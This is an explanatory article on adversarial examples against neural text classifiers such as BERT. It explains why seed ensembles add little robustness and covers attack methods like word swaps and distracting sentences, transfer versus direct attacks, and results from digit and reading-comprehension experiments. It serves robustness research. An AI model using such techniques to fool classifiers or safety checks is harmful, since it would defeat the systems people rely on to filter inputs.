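# Why ensembling gives little protection against adversarial examples in neural text models

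## Adversarial examples in text, and why averaging models seemed a promising defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, although a human reader would still give the same answer. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, called its members, by averaging or voting. Ensembles usually make somewhat fewer ordinary mistakes than their members. Researchers have asked since at least 2014 whether ensembles also resist adversarial examples, and the results for neural text classifiers have mostly been disappointing.

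### From text to a probability

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of labels, for instance "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The network looks up a vector of numbers for each token, its embedding, and passes these vectors through many layers that mix in information from the surrounding tokens. A last layer, the classification head, turns the result into one score z for each label. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

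p(y | x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If "positive" scores 2.0 and "negative" scores 0.5, the probability of "positive" is 82%. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers, so it is 1.5 here if "positive" is right. The classifier is right as long as the margin is above zero. An attacker has to push the margin below zero by changing the text without changing the right answer.

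Most classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains this model further on labelled examples of the task.

### What counts as a small change

An attacker could alter the review "The acting is terrible and the story never gets going" in several ways. A character edit turns "terrible" into "terrib1e". A person still recognises the word, but the software splits it into different tokens, so the network no longer receives the embedding it learned for "terrible". A synonym swap replaces "terrible" with "dire". The attacker could also leave the original text unchanged and add a distracting sentence, such as "My sister's wedding the day before was wonderful", a method best known from attacks on reading-comprehension systems. All three altered reviews are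 still negative, so any that the classifier labels "positive" is an adversarial example.

Images have a fairly natural definition of a small change. Digital pictures often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) reasoned that a classifier should therefore give the same label to two images whose pixels all differ by less than that. The attacker can then be limited by a single number, the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

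Text has no such number, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "terrible" to "dire". Counting edits is a poor substitute, since inserting "not" adds one word and reverses the right answer, while a careful paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, write the limit as G(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where x is the original text, x̃ is the altered text, and G is only a proxy for how noticeable the alteration is. Some defenders have instead tried training on small shifts of the embeddings, which vary continuously. But a shifted embedding need not correspond to any word, which may explain the limited success of such methods.

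A robustness figure means little unless the attack and its limits are stated. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still answers correctly under a stated attack. To measure it, researchers run the attack on the test set and score the model on the resulting inputs, which include both successful alterations and inputs on which the attack failed, as *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) explains.

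Undefended text classifiers lose most of their accuracy under attack. Wang and Lin attacked models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using TextFooler, a program that substitutes words. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 6.6%, RoBERTa's from 93.8% to 7.8%, and that of the newer DeBERTa from 95.2% to 8.6%. TextBugger, another automatic attack, left accuracy between 28% and 40%. These models are small by present standards, with 109 to 184 million parameters. Both attacks date from before 2021, so a stronger one might reduce accuracy even further.

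### How to make a seed ensemble

A random seed is a number that starts a program's random-number generator. Bethard (2022) explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* that a neural network typically uses the generator to set its starting weights, and may also use it to choose which units to switch off during training and which examples go into each batch. A seed ensemble combines the results of training the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the seed.

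When a network is trained from scratch, all its starting weights are random. In fine-tuning, all members of the ensemble start with the same pretrained weights, and only the new classification head is random. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) used this set-up to fine-tune 200 copies of a model with different seeds. Batch order matters because each update builds on the weights left by earlier updates, so two runs that process the same examples in different orders end up with different weights. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, called the dropout mask, at each training step. With different masks, different parts of the network learn from a given example.

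The effects of these sources of randomness overlap a good deal. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varied data order and starting weights in language models trained from scratch, and found that varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that varying both raised the disagreement between members by only about 4% compared with varying starting weights alone.

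There are several ways to combine S members. Averaging probabilities gives

p(y) = (1/S) Σ_s p_s(y)

whereas averaging scores amounts to averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling, so that the result again adds up to 1:

p(y) ∝ exp[ (1/S) Σ_s log p_s(y) ]

A majority vote discards the probabilities and counts only each member's preferred label. The rules usually agree. Suppose, however, that there are two labels and three members give the right one probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01. The vote is right by two to one, and the mean probability of 0.54 also picks the right label. Averaging the scores gives the right label a probability of only 0.35, so the answer is wrong. This happens because a probability close to zero corresponds to a very low score, which can outweigh two moderate ones. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the vote is still right and both averages are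 wrong.

### What seeds and ensembles do to ordinary accuracy

The random seed can matter a great deal, depending on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 percentage points on a large set of question pairs, but 18 points on one small task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. A spread that wide on a yes-or-no task suggests that some runs failed to train. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports a similar failure in one of ten RoBERTa runs on one dataset, where the model did not correctly identify any positive cases.

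Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, found that BERT's accuracy on financial sentiment averaged 0.88 over 100 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.065. Resampling the test set changed the result by only about 0.005. They did little to tune the training, so their figures probably overstate the instability of a carefully trained model. Larger models have this problem too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed were up to 7.7 points apart in accuracy, a larger difference than any change of data or method produced in that study.

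An ensemble evens out some of this luck and often gains a little beyond that. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.55% for a single BERT model on film-review sentiment and 93% for an ensemble of three. On news classification with the small model TinyBERT, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports 0.94 for both the average member and the ensemble. Gains can be larger. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text and averaged the scores of several such runs. Mean accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.8% for one model to 38.8% for two, 40.4% for four and 40.6% for eight, so four models gave almost all of the benefit.

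The gain is so small for many fine-tuned classifiers probably because their members share most of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained runs that shared a history and then branched. By their fitted formula, runs that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent runs would show. When they trained only small add-on modules, called adapters, on top of a shared late checkpoint, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) makes the same point about models fine-tuned from a common ancestor, which tend to settle in the same low-error region of the space of weights. In an extreme case from outside text classification, *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found that adapters from 15 seeds computed nearly the same function and that the part specific to each seed carried no useful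 signal. The Llama result shows, however, that a shared start does not rule out a real gain.

### The private-quirks hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues raised a hypothesis to test: an ensemble might also resist attack because individual models have "strange quirks", and averaging over many models makes adversarial examples "wash out".

The strongest argument for averaging starts from the fact that no network learns its task perfectly, so each has weak spots where a harmless edit turns the margin negative. Where these lie depends on accidents of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. An edit found by attacking one member exploits that member's accidents, so it should hardly move the other members' margins, and the average should stay on the right side. To fool the whole ensemble, the attacker would need an edit that hits a weak spot in most members at once,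 and such edits should become rarer with every member added. The jury theorem supports the same conclusion, since a majority grows more accurate with size when its members "err independently" (Maloyan, 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*) and each is right more than half the time.

The hypothesis is reasonable, because models trained with different seeds do differ. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that changing only the starting weights or only the data order made the outputs of otherwise identical language models distinguishable. Seeds also matter more on unfamiliar inputs, which adversarial examples presumably are. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks trained with different seeds were equally accurate on familiar data but differed on a new kind of data. Kim and colleagues cite a theory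 by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) that a single network tends to learn only one of several features that would each suffice to classify the data, while independently trained networks learn different ones. If so, an edit that destroys one feature should mislead only some of the ensemble's members.

But ordinary errors already gave some reason to doubt this defence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the RoBERTa models of Zhou and colleagues were right 85.05% of the time on average. Two models with different seeds gave the same answer on 94.78% of the questions and were both right on 82.44%, so they were both wrong on 12.34%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 2.2%. More than four fifths of one model's mistakes therefore recurred in a model with another seed, and averaging cannot correct a mistake that all members make. These were errors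 on natural text, and an attacker's edits could behave differently because they are tailored to a particular model.

### Transfer, direct and adaptive attacks

Experiments have to show whether they do behave differently, and the result depends on what the attacker can see. An adversarial example transfers if it was made against one model and also fools another. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on a substitute model and then tries it on the real target, which may be an ensemble, "without target-side adaptation", as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) puts it. The attacker needs no access to the target while searching. However, a failed transfer attack is hard to interpret when evaluating a defence. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that success depends strongly on how similar the two models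 are. The target may have just as many weak spots as the substitute, but in different places.

A direct attack searches for adversarial examples using the outputs or gradients of the whole ensemble. A gradient measures how the output responds to a slight change in each part of the input. Averaging doesn't prevent this attack, because the averaged output is itself a function of the text. The attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network that takes S times as much computation to run.

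An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A direct attack on a plain average is already close to adaptive, but the two differ more when a defence hides information. If a majority vote returns only a label, a simple search gets no information about which edits help, because most single edits leave the label unchanged. The search may then fail even though adversarial examples are plentiful, while an attacker who knows about the vote could work on the average of the members' scores instead. Wang and Lin describe a related effect in single models, known in the literature as an "illusion of robustness", in which extreme confidence makes the probabilities so insensitive to edits that they no longer guide the attack.

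A defence should be judged by the strongest attack against it, because a failed attack on an input does not prove that no adversarial version of that input exists. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and the lowest measurement is the most informative. A real attacker can also choose whichever method works. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and gives the attack access to all of it. This precaution is still necessary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 defences for large language models against strong adaptive attacks, and none withstood them.

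Withstanding adversarial examples built against one member is therefore weak evidence that a seed ensemble is robust. If the members really do not share weak spots, robust accuracy should remain high even when the attacker searches for examples that fool the averaged model.

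## What averaging can cancel and what it cannot

Averaging shrinks the differences between ensemble members but keeps what they have in common, so adding members helps less the more they share. If each model responds roughly linearly to small changes, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

### Shared and private parts of the gradient

Suppose all M members of an ensemble classify a text correctly with the same margin m. The text's token embeddings, joined end to end, form one long vector. The gradient g_i of member i's margin with respect to this vector points in the direction that raises the margin fastest, and its length G is the rate of increase. A step of length d in the opposite direction lowers the margin by about dG, so the smallest step that fools this member has length about m/G. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) derive a similar relation in *Reducing Adversarial Example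 Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* and warn that short gradients can make a model look safer than it is.

Cosine similarity measures how far two gradients agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Let every pair of members have similarity r, and split each gradient into a shared part s and a private part u_i:

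g_i = s + u_i

The private parts are at right angles to s and to one another. The shared part then accounts for a fraction r of each gradient's squared length, and the private part for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging leaves s unchanged, while the private parts partly cancel. By Pythagoras' theorem, the average of M private parts has squared length (1 − r)G²/M. The averaged gradient therefore has length

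G √(r + (1 − r)/M) = G √((1 + (M − 1)r)/M)

If the ensemble averages scores and all members rank the same label second, the ensemble's margin is still m. The smallest damaging step is then √(M/(1 + (M − 1)r)) times as long as for one member.

| Similarity r | 3 members | 10 members | Limit for many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
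| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

With ten members and unrelated gradients, the attacker has to move 3.16 times as far. A similarity of only 0.1 reduces this factor to 2.29, and a similarity of 0.5 reduces it to 1.35. At 0.5, adding more members can never raise the factor above 1.41, because the private components average out and leave only s. Ten members are already close to this limit, with s making up 91% of the averaged gradient's squared length.

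The same arithmetic explains how an ensemble can resist transfer attacks and still be easy to attack directly. If two members have perpendicular gradients, a small step against one gradient does not change the other member's margin, so transfer should mostly fail. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam and colleagues, 2018) reports roughly this for pairs of small digit classifiers, with a median transfer success rate of about 92% for pairs trained to have parallel gradients and 17% for pairs trained to have perpendicular ones. But an attacker who can see both members can step against their average gradient, and this step needs to be only √2 (about 1.41) times as long as a step against one member. Adam and colleagues describe this as doubling the perturbation because they count the multiplier on the averaged gradient, which is shorter by a factor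 of √2. They note that even doubling is probably not enough protection when the original change was imperceptible.

Opposed gradients would stop such a step. With two members at r = −1, the averaged gradient is zero. Larger ensembles cannot have every pair fully opposed, because the pairwise similarities of M gradients cannot all be below −1/(M − 1), which is −0.11 for ten members. Opposition is also undesirable, since any small change that raised one member's confidence in the right answer would lower the other's. *TRS* (2021), a paper on transfer between image classifiers, describes such a pair as contradictory rather than diverse.

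*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes rating an ensemble by the share of directions that lower every member's confidence at once. For ten gradients at right angles, this share is only 1 in 1,024, so random changes would seldom succeed. But an attacker who follows the gradients finds such a direction immediately, and one always exists as long as no member's gradient is a linear combination of the others. A text of 20 tokens has 15,360 embedding coordinates in the smaller version of BERT, which leaves ample room for ten gradients to be linearly independent.

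### The same limit with whole words

A text attacker cannot take steps of arbitrary length, because each embedding has to belong to a real token. Suppose three models each have a margin of 2.0 on a review and the attacker can choose among three word swaps. For simplicity, assume the effects of the swaps add up.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of swap A | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.00 |
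| Effect of swap B | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.03 |
| Effect of swap C | −2.1 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.67 |
| Margin after C | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.33 |
| Margin after A and B | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.03 |

Swap C exploits a quirk of model 1. Used alone, it fools that model but leaves the average margin at 1.33. Neither swap A nor swap B fools any model when used alone, but each lowers all three models' margins by similar amounts. Together they lower the average margin by 2.03, so the ensemble is wrong even though model 3 is still right.

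A transfer attack built on model 1 would stop after swap C and fail against the ensemble. A direct attack ranks the swaps by their effect on the average margin, so it would use B and A instead of C, changing one more word than an attack on model 1 alone.

This is the added effort compared with attacking model 1 alone. Model 2 alone also takes two swaps, and model 3 alone withstands all three together, since they lower its margin by only 1.7. On this review, the ensemble is stronger than its weakest member and weaker than its strongest. Nobody knows in advance which member will be weak on a given text, so the ensemble offers some protection against an unlucky choice of model.

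A majority vote also gets the review wrong after A and B, by two to one, but a vote and an average can give different answers. If a swap lowered model 1's margin by 7 and left the other two unchanged, the average margin would fall to −0.33, but the vote would still be right. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes this problem in three models with the same type of defence but different initialisations. Adding up their scores improved robustness only marginally, although two of the three were still right on most of the attacked examples.

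A majority vote lets the attacker ignore nearly half the members. With nine members whose gradients are at right angles, the shortest step that fools five of them is 2.24 times as long as the step that fools one, while fooling the average takes a step 3 times as long. If the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients is 0.5, the factors are 1.29 and 1.34, so voting and averaging give almost the same protection. Unequal weights are also unlikely to help when the members differ only in their random seed. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) optimised the weights of five models with the same architecture and got about one fifth for each, because the models were similarly robust.

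### Theorems about majority votes

Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if voters err independently and are all right with the same probability, above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as their (odd) number grows. If an edit fools each member of an ensemble independently with probability 30%, it fools a majority of three members 21.6% of the time and a majority of eleven only 7.8%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a version for adversarial examples, in which the vote's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of members. A companion theorem allows weak correlation between members.

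The theorem works in reverse when members are wrong more often than right. If an edit independently fools each member with probability 70%, it fools a majority of three 78.4% of the time and a majority of eleven 92.2% of the time. This matters for text because when Wang and Lin attacked undefended classifiers with TextFooler, accuracy fell below 10%. The theorem's premises are more plausible for transfer attacks, since edits made against another model may fool each member less often.

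Independence is harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because common causes such as shared evidence influence them all. Members of a seed ensemble likewise share their architecture, training data and often pretrained weights.

If these common causes are held fixed, the ensemble's members differ only in their random seeds. Suppose an altered text is chosen without knowledge of those seeds, and a fraction q of all possible seeds would produce a model that classifies it correctly. The members' seeds are drawn at random, so their errors on that text are independent. As the ensemble grows, its vote becomes almost certainly right if q is above one half and almost certainly wrong if q is below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem of this kind and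 concludes that a large group is only "as good as the facts".

On most natural texts q is above one half, so adding members helps. But an attacker chooses the text and needs only one permitted edit that brings q below one half. Adding members then makes the wrong answer more certain.

An attacker who can query the ensemble itself can also try many edits and keep one that works. Suppose that each candidate edit fools each of three members independently with probability 10%. It then fools a majority with probability 2.8%. But if the attacker can try 100 such edits, and their effects are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 94%. With eleven members, the probability for a single edit drops to 0.03%, and the attacker needs about 10,000 candidates for the same chance of success. A 20-word review with ten possible substitutes per word offers 19,000 ways to swap two words. Real edits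 overlap in their effects, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that an attacker with enough candidates can be almost certain to succeed even when the members' errors on any given edit are independent.

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) prove that an average of two networks has a lower expected error than one network on pairs of similar examples with different labels. The theorem assumes limited curvature, which adversarial training tends to produce, and networks that do not perform too badly on these pairs. But it applies to a given dataset and does not bound the error on inputs that an attacker selects against the finished average.

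A guarantee against chosen inputs needs a stronger premise. Maloyan proves that a vote is safe on a text if a majority of members all give the same label to that text and to every permitted alteration of it. Whatever the attacker does, these members keep voting for that label and outnumber the rest. Maloyan also notes that the jury theorem's accuracy result does not by itself establish robustness. That would require each member to be right on all permitted alterations of a text with probability above one half, independently of the others.

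How much voting improves robustness depends on which inputs each member is robust on. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) gives an example with three members, each robust on 50 of 100 inputs. If each of 75 inputs has exactly two robust members, the vote is robust on those 75. If all three members are robust on the same 50 inputs, the vote is guaranteed to be robust only on those 50. In the worst case, all three are robust on the same 25 inputs and each is robust on a different 25 of the remaining 75, so the vote is guaranteed to be robust only on the 25 they share.

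The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an ensemble has three members, and each of three permitted edits fools only one member, a different one each time. No member is robust, yet the vote is always right. This is the extreme case of the private-quirks hypothesis, and the theorem cannot show that the vote is robust. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) accordingly found that checking members one by one was almost useless for certifying majority votes in large ensembles.

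### Bounds on transfer and the limits of the first-order picture

Real networks are curved, so their gradients change as the input moves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, prove a version of the gradient argument that allows for this. Let R be the largest step the attacker may take, and let β limit how quickly each member's gradient can change. With equal weights, and margins measured in probabilities, the average is safe if

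length of averaged gradient ≤ (average margin)/R − βR

for every wrong label. It cannot be safe if the left side exceeds (average margin)/R + βR for any wrong label. With β = 0 the two conditions meet and the first-order formula is exact. Otherwise there is a gap of 2βR between them, in which the theorem gives no answer, and the gap widens as the attacker's steps get longer.

This theorem guarantees almost nothing about ordinary networks because they are too curved. Yang and colleagues therefore smoothed their models by combining predictions over many noisy copies of each input. They could then prove that no change up to a given size alters the answer. On small colour photographs, for changes up to size 1.5, they could certify correct answers for 21.9% of test images with one model and 24.2% with a plain average of three.

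*TRS* gives bounds on transfer itself. They concern the probability that an attack aimed at a particular wrong label fools two models F and G at once. The bounds use each model's loss, a number that is large when the model gives a label a low probability. For sufficiently small changes,

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on ordinary data, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on any ordinary input, ε is the size of the change, and B is the maximum length of a loss gradient. S is the highest similarity between the two models' loss gradients at any input, and β again limits curvature. The square root term is the averaging formula for two members. Lowering S from 1 to 0 reduces the bracket only from 2 to 1.71, so perpendicular gradients alone do not make the bound small.

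The matching lower bound has the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the lowest gradient similarity at any input, and C and k depend on the individual models and the attack. The bound guarantees more transfer when the gradients are better aligned at every input. Both bounds become looser as curvature increases.

Simple models unavoidably share some adversarial directions. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that all linear classifiers that separate the same dataset share adversarial directions. Linear classifiers trained on independent samples from one source also share them with high probability, and the result extends to large classes of two-layer networks. Deeper networks can share many directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an average of about 44 mutually perpendicular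 adversarial directions per input for one image classifier, of which about 25 also fooled a second one. Removing a single shared direction would therefore leave an attacker many others.

The first-order picture can be badly wrong when it predicts safety. Two models may have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries, the surfaces where their answers change, run close together. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *TRS* tested an ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity. The ensemble had 66.2% robust accuracy against an attack that took one gradient step, but 0.0% against an attack that took 50 smaller steps with the same limit on the total change.

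*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found the same discrepancy in five large image classifiers. When images were altered in repeated small steps to fool four of the models, the fifth classified at most 6% of them correctly. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 17, compared with 22 to 23 for attacks on single models, though these figures are only roughly comparable because the attacks did not search for the smallest change. The models' gradients were almost perpendicular, so the formula would predict that an attack on four models needs about twice the usual change and has little effect on the fifth. Plots for one image showed that the models' decision boundaries lay close together, which helps explain the transfer.

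A gradient describes the loss only near the original input, and an attacker can move to a point where the members' gradients agree more. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add second-order terms to the analysis. They find that an adversarial example should transfer well if it lies close to a point where each model does worst and if the models' losses change little around it. Their attack on image classifiers seeks out such points, which makes the members' gradients more similar. The attacker therefore partly controls r in the averaging formula, and the value of r at the original input can overstate the protection. That value is probably an even poorer guide for text, because each swap replaces a whole embedding instead of moving it slightly.

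## Experiments that attacked seed ensembles directly

The averaging formula does not determine how much the weaknesses of separately trained networks overlap. Researchers can measure this overlap without assuming anything about gradients or curvature by attacking the whole ensemble and recording how often its averaged answer is wrong. They have rarely done this with networks that differ only in their seeds. The clearest and oldest example is on images.

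### Twelve networks that read handwritten digits

To test whether quirks wash out, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks in 2014 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had its own seed, which determined its starting weights, dropout masks and batches. They then altered the test images in a single step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is the loss and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by the same amount ε, becoming lighter or darker depending on which raises the loss. In the experiment, ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel in the original is either ink or blank paper.

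The ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack used all twelve, and almost as many, 87.9%, when it used only one. A single network of the same kind misclassified 89.4% of images altered to fool it, so averaging twelve networks brought no benefit against a direct attack.

The direct attack was too strong to reveal a moderate benefit. If the members' gradients had a similarity of 0.5, the averaging formula implies that an attacker would need a step about 1.36 times as long against twelve members as against one. A change of 0.25 would then affect the ensemble about as much as a change of 0.18 affects a single network, which may already be enough to fool it on most digits. Goodfellow and colleagues reported ensemble results for only one value of ε, so their experiment cannot distinguish a small benefit from none.

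The transfer result is more informative. If the twelve members' gradients were unrelated, a step against one member's gradient would lower the average margin by only a twelfth as much as it lowers that member's own margin. A change of 0.25 would then do no more harm than a change of about 0.02 aimed at a single network. Such a small change would be unlikely to produce an error rate of 87.9%, so the members must have shared much of their weakness.

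Adversarial training was far more effective than averaging against this attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial images to a single network's training data, its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The attack took only one step, so the results for both this network and the ensemble probably overstate their robustness.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the result to networks behaving almost linearly and learning similar weights from the same data. *FireBERT* (2020) argues that BERT-based text classifiers are far enough from linear to justify "another look" at ensembles. The objection is reasonable, and text models need their own experiments, because twelve networks that classify digits cannot show how language models behave.

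### Reading comprehension with a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked both single models and ensembles. The systems had to answer a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang scored each answer by F1, which combines the share of the selected words that belong to the right answer with the share of the right answer that the system selected. They used 1,000 questions and four attacks, all of which leave the paragraph unchanged and add words at its end:

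- AddSent adds a grammatical sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Crowdworkers prepared up to five such sentences per question, and the attack uses whichever one gives the system its worst score.
- AddOneSent adds one of these sentences at random, without consulting the system.
- AddAny adds ten words that need not make sense. A search chooses them from common words and the words of the question, guided by the probabilities that the system assigns to possible answers.
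- AddCommon runs the same search with common words only.

In one case, the question asked for the quarterback who was 38 at a particular Super Bowl, and the correct answer in the paragraph was John Elway. Jia and Liang added a sentence about the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean at an invented "Champ Bowl". The ensemble version of BiDAF, a question-answering network published in 2016, had originally answered correctly, but after the addition it answered "Jeff Dean".

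Jia and Liang ran all four attacks on two neural networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. AddSent, AddAny and AddCommon queried the system being attacked, so their scores on the ensembles come from direct attacks.

| F1 score | No attack | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
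| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |

They also ran AddSent on three more systems that had both a single and an ensemble version.

| F1 score | No attack, single | No attack, ensemble | AddSent, single | AddSent, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 78.2 | 81.1 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| SEDT | 76.9 | 80.1 | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 | 79.1 | 46.6 | 46.2 |

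Across the five pairs, the ensembles scored 3.0 points higher than the single models on ordinary questions but only 0.5 points higher under AddSent, which lowered the single models' scores by 39.8 points on average and the ensembles' by 42.3. With 1,000 questions, differences of a point or two between individual systems could be chance, but a large benefit from ensembling would have shown up in at least one of the five pairs. Architecture mattered more. Both versions of Mnemonic Reader scored about six points higher than the other systems, which Jia and Liang tentatively attributed to a layer that relates distant parts of the paragraph.

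The errors may explain why averaging helped so little. In 96.6% of the cases where AddSent turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four systems examined selected words from the added sentence. The question shared an exact run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where BiDAF's ensemble stayed right, but in only 21.0% of those where it failed. The systems seem to have chosen the passage that best matched the wording of the question. Another copy trained on the same data would probably do the same, so averaging would preserve this tendency.

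Averaging did make very long wrong answers less common. BiDAF chooses the start and end of its answer separately, so an added sentence can shift the end without shifting the start. The single model gave answers of more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures, compared with 1.6% for the ensemble. Yet BiDAF's score under AddSent did not improve, so averaging apparently replaced some very long wrong answers with shorter wrong ones.

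AddCommon is the important exception. Under this attack, the Match-LSTM and BiDAF ensembles scored 12.1 and 10.9 points higher than the single models, compared with 4.0 and 4.5 points higher without an attack. The attack still lowered the ensembles' scores by 24 and 27 points, compared with 33 and 34 for the single models, so averaging prevented about a fifth to a quarter of the drop.

The difference between AddCommon and AddAny fits the distinction between private and shared weaknesses. A search limited to common words can't copy the question's wording, so it has to find odd combinations that distract a particular network, and these may well vary from one training run to the next. AddAny can also use words from the question, which probably distract every member. Under that attack, Match-LSTM's ensemble gained 4.1 points while BiDAF's lost 2.1. However, the search stopped after a fixed number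 of passes, so the ensembles' gain under AddCommon may instead have occurred because the search was too short to succeed against them.

### What an attack on one model hides

Jia and Liang also tested every version of BiDAF and Match-LSTM on the examples they had built for the others. In their AddAny table, each column shows the system used in the search, and each row shows the system that then answered the question.

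| F1 score of | Words against single Match-LSTM | Words against Match-LSTM ensemble | Words against single BiDAF | Words against BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 7.6 | 44.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 54.1 | 11.7 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| BiDAF, single | 57.1 | 50.4 | 4.8 | 25.0 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 60.9 | 54.8 | 46.4 | 2.7 |

BiDAF's ensemble scores only 2.7 when the search for adversarial words runs against the ensemble itself. On words chosen against the single model, the ensemble scores 46.4 and the single model 4.8. A defender who tested the ensemble only on words chosen against the single model would overestimate its protection, because this transfer attack misses adversarial examples that the direct search finds.

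Ensembles can also help attackers, because examples built against them transfer better to other models. Words chosen against BiDAF's ensemble lowered the scores of both versions of Match-LSTM by over nine points more than words chosen against the single BiDAF. When the two models swapped roles, the difference was six to seven points. This is expected, because a search against an average makes progress mainly with words that hurt many members at once, and those words are more likely to hurt an unrelated model too.

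The difference between transfer and direct attacks was much smaller with AddSent. The BiDAF ensemble scored 37.4 on sentences chosen against a single BiDAF model and 34.2 on sentences chosen against the ensemble. For Match-LSTM, the scores were 33.4 and 29.4. A sentence that imitates the question works on all of these systems, so access to the target model helps the attacker little.

These results do not fully isolate the effect of the seed. Jia and Liang used published ensembles and did not describe how the members differed, so the members may have differed in more than their seeds. Any such differences should have made the ensembles more robust than pure seed ensembles, if they had any effect. The systems also date from 2016 and 2017, before BERT, and their members lacked the extensive shared pretraining of today's fine-tuned ensembles.

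### Nine malware detectors

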